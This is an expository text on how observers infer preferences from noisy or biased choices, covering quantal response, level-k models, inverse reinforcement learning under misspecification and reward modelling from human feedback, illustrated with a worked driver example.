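As β grows, the probabilities approach the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey show that this is true in general. At intermediate values of β, the driver favors road A, which is worth more to her, because a noisy officer doesn't watch it quite often enough to cancel its advantage.

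This kind of prediction has done well in laboratory experiments. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, list successes in auctions, bargaining and coordination games. They also quote Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), who wrote that the model "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash".

### Counting steps of reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium puts all the error into the choice. Its players know exactly how noisy their opponents are, how noisy their opponents expect them to be, and so on without end. Level-k models put the error into the reasoning instead. Their players make no slips in choosing, but they stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

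Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model. Each player assumes that everyone else has taken fewer steps than she has, but knows the relative proportions of those lower types. The share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, where τ is the average number of steps:

f(k) = exp(−τ) τ^k / k!

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and the remaining 20% take more. A driver who takes one step expects the officer to pick a road at random, so she takes A. An officer who takes one step expects the driver to pick at random, so has no reason to prefer either road and also picks at random. An officer who takes two steps expects most drivers to take A, and so watches A. Drivers who take more than one step still expect the officer to be on A less than 80% of the time, so they take A too. Including people who take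 no steps, drivers take A 89% of the time and officers watch it 72% of the time.

With the same β for both players, quantal response can't match this, because no value of β makes the driver choose A more than about 73% of the time. It matches perfectly if the driver has a β of 5.3 and the officer a β of 1.2. The two models then fit the same data with very different descriptions of how the players think, so we have to change the game to tell which is right. If speeding on A becomes worth 9 instead of 4, the cognitive hierarchy model still predicts that drivers choose A 89% of the time, because all the thinking drivers already chose it. Quantal response with those two βs predicts over 99%.

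Haile and colleagues report that Camerer, Ho and Chong found quantal response poor at predicting play across different games when β, and so the amount of noise, was held fixed. The amount of noise that fits best seems to vary with the size of the payoffs and with players' experience. The model has done better within a single game. In 1996 Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey studied centipede games, where two players take turns either claiming the larger share of a pot or passing. In their version the pot stayed the same size, but its division became more unequal with each pass. They found that quantal response fitted better than a model in which players learn as they go.

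A player can also make both kinds of error. The calculation that led to 0.722 included a driver who responds to an officer choosing at random, and then an officer who responds to that driver. Players who stop there reason for only a few steps and still choose noisily. Zhu and colleagues combined both kinds of error in their models of play.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

Haile and colleagues question how much a good fit in a single game can show. They prove that if the noise need not follow the Gumbel distribution, quantal response can reproduce any pattern of play in any game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the noise on each option is independent of the noise on the others and averages zero.

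Their proof also covers a person choosing alone, such as our driver. Suppose road A has a reward of 3 and road B a reward of 2, and she takes B nine evenings in ten. Suppose also that A has no noise, while the noise on B is +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. B then looks worth 3.5 on nine evenings in ten, when she takes it, and −11.5 on the other, when she takes A. Noisy maximisation fits her choices perfectly, although she nearly always takes the worse road. So someone who sees her choose from only one set of roads, and who allows any noise of this kind, learns nothing about her rewards.

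Nearly all researchers exclude such lopsided noise by assuming the Boltzmann rule, under which she could never choose B more than half the time. But even the Boltzmann version can rule out less than its close fit suggests. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper in which each player has three options, one of them clearly bad. Once β is large enough for players to avoid the bad option, the model can fit almost any division between the other two, as long as players choose the better one at least as often. Most theories of how people play would predict something similar.

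Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005 with "regular" quantal response equilibrium. It doesn't specify the noise, but places four conditions on how players respond to expected rewards:

- Every option has some chance of being chosen.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly as rewards change.
- If one option's expected reward rises and the others stay the same, players choose it more often.
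- Players choose options with higher expected rewards more often than options with lower ones.

The fourth condition alone rules out a driver who takes B nine times in ten. In the game with the officer, it requires her to take A more than half the time if he watches A less than 80% of the time, and it requires him to favor whichever road she favors. Apart from the Nash equilibrium, both requirements can hold only if p is above 0.5 and q is between 0.5 and 0.8, which excludes 85% of all pairs. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* uses a similar game to show how strong such restrictions can be without any formula for the noise. These restrictions don't help to choose between the two models here because the cognitive hierarchy prediction of 0.89 and 0.72 also satisfies them.

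Haile and colleagues prefer to test the model across games. If the noise has the same distribution in each game, changing the payoffs should shift choices towards the options whose expected rewards rose most relative to the others. An experimenter can check this from the observed choices without knowing the distribution. Assuming the same distribution in every game is a strong assumption, because people may well make larger misjudgements when larger sums are involved.

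Experiments that hold the noise distribution fixed have given mixed results. Monica Capra and colleagues found in 1999 that one distribution could explain how play changed with the payoffs in the "traveler's dilemma", where two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage and the lower claim earns a bonus. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution in 2002 and rejected it. In 2003 they studied a game much like the one between the driver and the officer, and rejected the assumption that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. They could fit the players' choices only after adding a parameter for risk aversion, which changes how much players value each payoff rather than how noisily they choose.

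## What does the rule make of false beliefs and repeated errors?

A false belief leads a person to repeat the same mistake until she discovers it, whereas noise in reasoning makes her choices vary from one occasion to the next. If she walks across town to a café without knowing that it is closed, an observer who assumes she knew will look for a reward that explains the walk, even though she did not want to visit a closed café.

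Standard methods assume that the decision-maker's expectations are correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices. In the basic framework both fields share, a single set of probabilities describes both what happens after each action and what the decision-maker expects to happen.

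Allowing for a false belief can reverse the observer's conclusion. After our driver took road C five evenings in a row, the observer, who used β = 1, concluded that she prefers C, although he had started with odds of a thousand to one against it. Suppose he also allows a 1% chance, whatever her preferences, that she believes A and B are shut and so takes C every evening. After the same five evenings, he assigns a probability of 0.98 to her preferring A and being wrong about the roads, and 0.02 to her preferring C.

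The result depends on the 1% probability he initially gave the false belief. If he had thought it less likely than about one in 5,700, he would still have concluded that she prefers C. Each further evening on C favors the false belief by only 1.4 to 1, so watching her for longer is a slow way to tell the two explanations apart. He would learn much more from an evening when she can see from the junction that road A is open.

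### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a model that makes this kind of inference about a person walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. She follows the Boltzmann rule at each step, but the exponent contains the total reward she expects given her own beliefs. She updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule as she sees more of the grid.

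The model also includes hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If the steps are days and k is 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so she prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23, so she prefers to wait the extra day for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

The same reversal can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10, with k = 1. The short route to the café passes a donut store after four steps and reaches the café after six. From home, the donut counts as 6/5 = 1.20 and the café as 10/7 = 1.43, so she sets off for the café. One step from the donut store, the donut counts as 6/2 = 3 and the café as 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in for a donut.

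Evans and colleagues call an agent "Naive" if she doesn't foresee this change of mind and "Sophisticated" if she does. A Sophisticated agent may take a detour to avoid the donut store. If the detour adds one step, the café's discounted value from home is 10/8 = 1.25, which is still higher than the donut's.

The observer doesn't know her rewards, her beliefs, her type, k or β. He starts with independent priors that treat all values within a range as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule to every combination at once:

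P(rewards, beliefs, type, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | rewards, beliefs, type, k, β) × P(rewards, beliefs, type, k, β)

In one scenario, she takes a long route to the vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the donut store, or she may have chosen at random. She may also have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café when she found out. Joint inference links what she believed to what she likes. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles, because she would have taken the same route either way.

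Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen her choose the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when she then ended up at the donut store, and avoiding temptation as the best when she took the long way round.

In the second experiment, people knew nothing about her beliefs or earlier choices and wrote their own explanations. Evans and colleagues sorted most of these into four categories. For both routes, the same three categories ranked highest in the model's results and in people's explanations, with time inconsistency below false beliefs and simple preferences. This is an easy test, since two random rankings of four categories would have the same top three a quarter of the time.

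The third experiment asked 50 people about a walker who went to a donut store twice and to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because it attributed the donut visits to temptation, while a model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of the 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café. The 95% margin for 50 independent answers is about 14 percentage points, though the paper gives 7, so this result is indistinguishable from an even split. It still counts against the idea that people infer preferences simply from what someone chooses most often, because a large share of them didn't.

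The model's agreement with human judges doesn't show that either is right about the walker. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this by calling for a better standard. Their scenarios are also simple enough for the observer to list every possible belief, which would be impossible for most real decisions.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to language models, estimating both what a model values in repeated games and how it turns those values into choices. Averaging over the ways the model might turn values into choices gives a range of preferences that reflects uncertainty about its reasoning. The calculation assumes an account of the game and the other player, so if a language model misunderstands its partner in a way that this account leaves out, the error could end up in its estimated preferences.

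### People who misunderstand their controls

A person can also be wrong about what her actions do. When a sailor pushes a boat's tiller to the left, the boat turns right. A novice who doesn't know this pushes the tiller left to reach a pier on the left, and the boat heads for a pier on the right. If the pier she wants is worth 1 more than the other and β is 2, an observer who assumes that she understands the tiller assigns probability 0.88 to the wrong pier. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to understand it or have it backwards learns nothing from her push about which pier she wants.

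He can do better if he first asks her to steer towards a pier he names. If she pushes the tiller the wrong way, the probability that she has its effect backwards rises to 0.88. When she then pushes it left on a trip of her own, he can give a probability of 0.79 to the left pier being her goal. If she gets three such tests wrong, the probability for the left pier rises to 0.88, as high as if he had known about her mistake from the start.

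Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that a person follows the soft Bellman equations, but with her own idea of what her actions do:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)(R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability she assigns to reaching state s′ if she takes action a in state s, and R is the reward for that step. The algorithm first uses her actions on tasks with known rewards to find the T that makes those actions most probable. It then keeps this T fixed and infers her rewards in new tasks.

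One known task may not be enough, because if she always tries to reach the same place, the algorithm can fit her behaviour with a model in which she expects any action to take her straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They can also restrict T to outcomes that some action could actually produce, which helps when her beliefs about the controls are nearly correct.

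In a simulated grid world, standard reward inference failed when the simulated person misunderstood the controls, but recovered accurate rewards once it used the learned T. Learning T and the rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The known tasks supply information that actions alone can't. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's rewards and her way of choosing from her behaviour.

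Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. A program then worked out where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

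The improvement shows that the fitted model was useful, but it doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but can't react in time may also play as if it were slower. Players made 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it, which suggests that speed was a large part of their difficulty. Reddy and colleagues recognise a similar possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified model because the full one is too hard to use.

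### Errors that become habits

People can also repeat mistakes out of habit. Laidlaw and Dragan imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows her rewards, the Boltzmann rule predicts route B on the fifth day with the same probability as on the first, because it treats her errors as independent over time.

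Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential to whole policies. In their "Boltzmann policy distribution", a person has one policy and sticks to it:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and P₀(π) is the weight the policy has before the observer considers its reward. A parameter α controls how consistent people are under P₀. When α is small, most policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state. The observer then learns something about the policy, and so about future actions, from every action he sees.

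We can work this out for our driver if only roads A and B are open, with rewards of 3 and 2. The table gives the probability that she takes B on the next evening, with β = 1, α = 0.2 (the value in Laidlaw and Dragan's main experiments) and her average reward per evening as J:

| Evenings so far, all on road B | Boltzmann rule | Policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
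| 4 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

This fast learning depends on the scale of J. Laidlaw and Dragan define J as a discounted total, so with a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 every evening adds up to 100. With β still at 1, the observer would start out almost certain that she has no such habit, and even after four evenings on B, he would expect her there only 4% of the time. A modeller who moves from choices to policies therefore can't keep the same β.

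The policy version also changes what an observer infers about rewards. Suppose the driver picks one road by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and then takes it every evening. Five evenings on C then count as one choice, so they favor rewards of 0, 2 and 3 over rewards of 3, 2 and 0 by only 20 to 1, compared with more than three million to 1 if each evening is a separate choice. The observer who initially favored the second set by a thousand to 1 would still favor it by 50 to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but left testing this to later work.

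They tested its predictions on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game has far too many possible policies to list, so they trained a neural network to turn random numbers into varied policies that earn high rewards. They then used these policies to train a second network to predict a player's next action based on everything the player had done so far.

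Laidlaw and Dragan compared four models on recordings of people playing in three kitchens. The Boltzmann rule and a program trained to play optimally with a copy of itself did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, even though its only human data came from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

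Part of this advantage arose because most of the players' actions were to stay still, so any model that learned to predict this scored well. Even a version that had no information about the rewards, and started from random policies, seemed to rival the imitation model. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the stay-still actions, that version predicted poorly. The Boltzmann rule did better than before but still trailed the policy distribution and the imitation model. The policy distribution predicted the right action slightly less often than the imitation model.

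Laidlaw and Dragan also used each model to train a partner for the game. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored consistently higher than those trained with the Boltzmann rule, but the other player was a program that imitated people, so this was not a direct test with humans. Giving the partner a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, which is surprising if the policy distribution's main advantage is that it can adapt. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be hard to train.

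### What happens when an observer mistakes bias for noise

These models each correct for one or two kinds of error. To find out how much such corrections matter, *Human irrationality* compares eight kinds of simulated agent with a perfect planner. Each one comes from a change to the Bellman equation for an optimal agent:

| Type of agent | How it departs from perfect planning |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Chooses noisily |
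| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the outcomes of its actions are |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Discounts large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
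| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future |

The main tests used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible sets of rewards. The score was log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gives the true rewards. An observer who ignores the agent's behaviour and treats all 64 sets as equally likely has a log loss of 4.16. One who becomes confident in the wrong rewards and gives the true ones a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.9.

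When the observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann agents with β = 10, his conclusions were often much worse than when he knew the bias, and sometimes worse than if he had ignored the behaviour altogether. For example, a short-sighted agent goes to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon, and the observer concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

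The comparison with ignoring the behaviour depends on fixing β at 10. An observer free to lower β could always have done at least as well as ignoring the behaviour, because setting β to 0 amounts to the same thing. Lowering β would have made him less confident in the wrong answer, but it wouldn't have led him to the right one.

An observer who knew the type and degree of the bias could often learn more from a biased agent than from a perfect one. Given enough data, every type except prospect bias had at least one setting for which this was true. Bias can help because it may make an agent act differently under rewards for which a perfect agent would act the same. In a driving simulation, cars had to merge between two others, and the observer had to infer which of four weights they gave to speed. Cars that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Cars that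 planned only three steps ahead sometimes drove off the road to overtake, but only if they gave enough weight to speed. The typical probability that the observer assigned to the true weight was 0.50 for the cars that planned three steps ahead and 0.25, no better than guessing, for those that planned seven.

The Boltzmann rule has the same advantage over perfect choice. If road A is better than road B by 1, 2 or 3, a perfect driver takes A every time. A driver with β = 1 takes it with probability 0.731, 0.881 or 0.953, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much better A is. The paper proves that noisy choice can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect choice, but the proof assumes the observer knows the exact choice probabilities. To tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 11, an observer would have to distinguish one mistake in about 22,000 choices from one in about 60,000.

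In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias did much better than with the Boltzmann rule, even when he had the bias's strength wrong. He also did better when he mistook one kind of myopia for the other, thinking the agent discounted the future heavily when it actually ignored everything beyond a few steps. But each simulated agent had only one bias, and the observer knew which family it came from. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described, and the paper doesn't show how an observer would choose the right type for them.

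*Supervised Reward Inference* points out that even when the Boltzmann rule is wrong, an observer who assumes it will still identify the best actions, given enough data, if the person takes those actions more often than any others. Suppose A is best for our driver, but some bias leads her to take A on 50% of evenings, B on 30% and C on 20%. The observer's estimates of the rewards may be wrong, but he will still rank A first. If she usually takes B because she believes that A is shut, he will rank B first instead.

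### Agents that are still learning

People correct some false beliefs through experience. A driver who has just moved to town may start with poor estimates of how good each road is and improve them by trying each one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning, under two assumptions about how she learns.

One assumption is that she is a "no-regret" learner. Her regret is the total reward she loses by not taking the best road every evening, and a no-regret learner's average loss per evening shrinks towards zero. The observer can then simply assume that the road she took last is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total than she loses.

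But he can't learn the size of the rewards. If she takes road A every evening, she has no regret whether A is far better than the other roads or exactly as good. The paper proves that for any method the observer uses, there is a no-regret learner for whom the errors in his reward estimates never shrink on average.

The other assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates of the rewards that approach the truth. Her mistakes then reveal more. Let p(a) be the share of evenings on which she has taken road a so far. The observer estimates the rewards by inverting the Boltzmann formula:

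R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p(b) over all roads) + constant

The constant sets the sum of the rewards, which the observer can't infer from her choices. With β = 1 and shares of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, the formula gives rewards of 3, 2 and 0 if he sets their sum to 5. He also has to know β. The paper proves that if her estimates improve quickly enough, the average error in his estimates shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of evenings.

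This guarantee can take a long time to become useful, because it depends on how often the driver takes the worst road. Even if she knew the rewards from the start, it would take about 106,000 evenings, or 290 years, to guarantee with 95% confidence that no estimate is off by more than 1. The guarantee covers the worst case, but the observer's typical error would be only about 0.1 after 1,000 evenings. With β = 3, she takes road C so rarely that the main part of the bound is about 100 times larger.

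The guarantee also applies only after she has taken every road at least once. A driver who wrongly believes that A and B are shut never tries them, so she never finds out that she is wrong and the guarantee never applies.

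## Can choices alone separate goals from errors?

If the driver never tries roads A and B, the observer can't notice his mistake, however many evenings he watches her. Even a record of what she would do in every possible situation wouldn't tell him what she wants unless he also assumed something about how she errs. Some things would stay hidden even if her errors followed the Boltzmann rule exactly.

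### What stays hidden when the rule is true

From single choices, the observer learns only the differences between rewards multiplied by β. That is enough to rank the roads for one driver, but not to compare how strongly two people prefer them. Suppose a self-driving car carries two passengers. When they travel alone, one picks road A over road B 73% of the time, and the other picks B over A 88% of the time. Two explanations fit these choices equally well. If β is 1 for both, the second passenger's preference is twice as strong as the first's, and the car should take B. If β is 1 for the first passenger but 4 for the second, who chooses more consistently, the second's preference is only half as strong, and the car should take A.

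An observer can learn even less about rewards when choices come in sequence. If future rewards aren't discounted, he can add 5 to the reward for reaching a junction and subtract 5 from the reward for every road out of it without changing any of his predictions. He also can't tell how much each outcome of a chance event contributes to an average reward. Suppose a bridge is open half the time, and heading for it is worth 2 to the driver on average. He would predict the same choices whether she values an open bridge at 4 and a closed one at 0, or an open bridge at −6 and a closed one at 10 because she likes the diversion along the river.

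*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that two sets of rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of these two kinds of change and multiplying every reward by a positive number. An observer with the right choice rule and unlimited data therefore learns which of any two policies is better for the person choosing.

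But this holds only in the environment where he watched her. If repairs keep the bridge open 60% of the time, heading for it is worth 2.4 under the first account and 0.4 under the second. If the only other road is worth 1, the bridge is the better route under the first account but not the second.

### Every behaviour fits every goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops the assumption that the observer knows how the agent errs. It models a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

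Suppose our driver takes road A every evening. At least five pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Fast roads | Picks the best road |
| Slow roads | Picks the worst road |
| Nothing at all | Takes A whatever she wants |
| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever she in fact does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

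The second row reverses both the planner and the reward in the first. An anti-rational planner, which treats every reward as if it were its negative, produces the same behaviour with −R as planner p does with R. The Boltzmann rule has this symmetry too. Rewards of −3, −2 and 0 with β = −1 give our driver's usual probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, because the two minus signs cancel. Modellers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, but no record of people's choices could confirm this assumption.

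The general theorem is that for any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Observing the driver in more situations doesn't help separate her goals from her errors, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

The possible losses are large. Suppose a car must choose each evening between two roads, each with a reward anywhere from −1 to 1. If it always takes road A, it may lose 2 an evening compared with taking the better road, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, it may still lose 1 on average, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to all such problems. Whatever a machine does, some reward would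 make its loss at least half the largest possible.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists face this kind of problem all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the preference fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The argument has three steps:

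1. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the behaviour.
2. The last three pairs in the table are almost as simple as the behaviour. A program can build each of them by describing what the driver does and adding a short instruction, such as "give this a reward of 1".
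3. The right pair is more complex, because it says how far each choice falls short of what she wanted, and the behaviour alone doesn't contain that information.

The evidence offered for the third step includes anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, which seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to the bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

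Replacing R with −R and reversing the planner takes only a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, whatever the original is.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, since a designer would already have to know the right pair to build a language that favored it.

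The third step is easier to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann call their case for it mostly qualitative and state the result as a conjecture. If people do have goals and plan for them, their actual goals and planning methods may be the shortest description of their behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they describe the same behaviour and then relabel it. If each extra bit halves the prior probability of an explanation, even a relabelling that takes only 20 bits makes it about a million times less likely.

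This reply doesn't deal with the reversed pair, though, because "pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are equally short instructions, and a list of costs is as short as a list of rewards. Simplicity might rule out a driver who wants nothing, but it gives no clear reason to prefer a competent driver who likes fast roads to a perverse one who likes slow roads.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't help, because the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses different ones in different situations could still meet that requirement.

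A more practical objection is that nobody starts out so ignorant. We all assume that people get what they want more often than its opposite, which rules out the perverse driver. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people must share such assumptions, since they often reach the same conclusions about each other's motives. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and nobody could have learned them from behaviour alone. Goals can therefore still be inferred, but the inference always rests on an assumption about error, and the Boltzmann rule is one such assumption.

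### Which wrong assumptions still work?

No assumption about how people err will be exactly right, so the next thing to know is how wrong it can be. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives exact answers for an observer with unlimited data. The agent turns her true reward into behaviour in one way, and the observer assumes another. He finds a reward that would produce the behaviour under his assumption. The theorems establish when this reward is bound to agree with the true one, by two standards:

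| The observer assumes | When he still finds the best policies | When he still orders all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule | Every action has some chance, and the best actions are the most likely | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |
| Perfect choice | Never, if the assumption is wrong at all | Never, even if the assumption is right |

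The two standards differ widely in the top row. The biased driver, for example, chose A, B and C on 50%, 30% and 20% of evenings. Suppose her true rewards are 3, 2 and 0. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers rewards of 0.92, 0.41 and 0, which still puts A first. But if A closes, the observer may have to choose for her between B and an unmarked turn that is equally likely to lead to a road as good as A or one as bad as C. He values the turn at 0.46 and B at 0.41, so he takes the turn, although it is worth only 1.5 to her and B is worth 2.

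A wrong β can't cause this mistake, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. If her true β is 3 and he assumes 1, he infers rewards of 9, 6 and 0, and B's reward of 6 is still higher than the gamble's expected reward of 4.5.

The assumption of perfect choice is much more fragile. A driver who never errs takes A, the best road, every evening whether B is better or worse than C, so an observer can't learn the whole ordering from her choices. If she does err and takes all three roads in our usual proportions, an observer who assumes she never takes a worse road has to conclude that all three are equally good.

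The Boltzmann rule's tolerance has limits even when the observer only needs to find the best policy. Suppose the left turn is worth 3.1 at the fork where left leads straight home and right leads to the junction of roads A, B and C. A driver who likes variety values that junction at 3.349, so she turns right 56% of the time. An observer who assumes optimal Q-values wrongly concludes that the best road lies to the right, where the best option, A, is worth only 3.

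More importantly, the best action has to be the most likely one. The agent who misses the orange star in nine out of ten hard mazes breaks this condition, and so does the driver who thinks that A and B are shut. The theorem therefore allows for errors that make the best action less frequent, as long as no other action becomes more frequent than it.

The guarantee also fails when the observer or the driver is mistaken about the environment. If the observer thinks the bridge is open half the time and the driver knows it is open 60% of the time, he treats the two accounts of her feelings about the bridge as interchangeable, although only one fits her choices. The same happens if she is wrong about the 60%.

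A wrong discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose the driver gets a reward of 2 for going straight home, or 3 for stopping at a shop and then 0 for the drive home from there. She multiplies the reward of a second leg by 0.89, but the observer thinks she multiplies it by 0.90. Her true rewards fit what he sees, but so do rewards of −177 for reaching the shop and 200 for the drive home, because −177 + 0.90 × 200 is also 3. If he gives these rewards to a car that uses her real discount factor, the stop is worth −177 + 0.89 × 200 = 1, less than the 2 for going straight home, so the car skips the shop.

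### Small mistakes, large errors

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ordering of policies. In 2023 they had expected that it would give one, but left the matter to later work. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the rewards order all policies alike, 1 means they order them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. However small the error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, the inferred reward may be at least 0.5 away from the true one.

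They also consider small errors in the behaviour itself. Suppose A is better than B by 0.01 and β is 1, so the driver takes A 50.25% of the time. If B were better by 0.01, she would take A 49.75% of the time. These behaviours are almost identical, but they come from opposite orderings of A and B. Distinguishing either from a coin toss with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 evenings, or about 420 years, and a tiny unmodelled habit could shift her behaviour from one to the other.

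Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem. Rewards of 100.01 and 100 are large, but only the difference between them affects the agent's choices. Skalse and Abate show that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann rule, has this weakness.

The two papers are compatible because the direction of an error matters more than its size. If the driver's β is 0.1 when the observer assumes 1, and A is better than B by 1, her chance of taking A is 0.525 instead of 0.731. Despite this large change in behaviour, the observer still infers that she prefers A. A change from 0.5025 to 0.4975 is forty times smaller, but it leads the observer to infer that she prefers B.

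Both analyses also consider the worst case over all possible rewards, which can be very strange. Few drivers would value reaching a shop at −177 and leaving it at 200. If the observer knows that every reward is between −10 and 10, confusing discount factors of 0.89 and 0.90 changes the value of the stop by at most 0.1, which matters only if the two routes are nearly tied. Limiting rewards helps less over long periods, since a reward of 10 at every step forever is worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.90 and about 91 with 0.89. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in some such way, but warn that the restricted set must still include the true reward.

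If the observer reverses the order of two roads whose values differ by 0.01, the driver loses only 0.01 an evening. This mistake is trivial if she is nearly indifferent. But near-random choices can also come from a person who has a lot at stake and is overwhelmed by the decision, so the observer can't tell from choices alone whether the mistake is trivial.

### Feedback on two answers at a time

These problems arise in practice when developers train language models on human feedback. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

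P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Developers usually fix β, often at 1. If all judgements have the same β, this affects only the scale of the learned rewards. But suppose people judge arithmetic with a β of 3 and essays with a β of 0.5, and in each case the better answer has a true reward 1 higher than the other. The reward model learns a difference of 3 for arithmetic and 0.5 for essays. A system trained to maximise this reward gains six times as much from the better arithmetic answer as from the better essay, though the people who gave the feedback value both improvements equally.

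*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proposes estimating β separately for each type of feedback. To see why this could help, suppose a demonstration suggests that B is better than A by 1, while a comparison suggests that A is better than B by 1. If β is 1 for both, the evidence cancels. If β is 0.1 for demonstrations because they are hard to give, and 10 for comparisons because they are easy, the demonstration favors B by about 1.1 to 1 and the comparison favors A by about 22,000 to 1.

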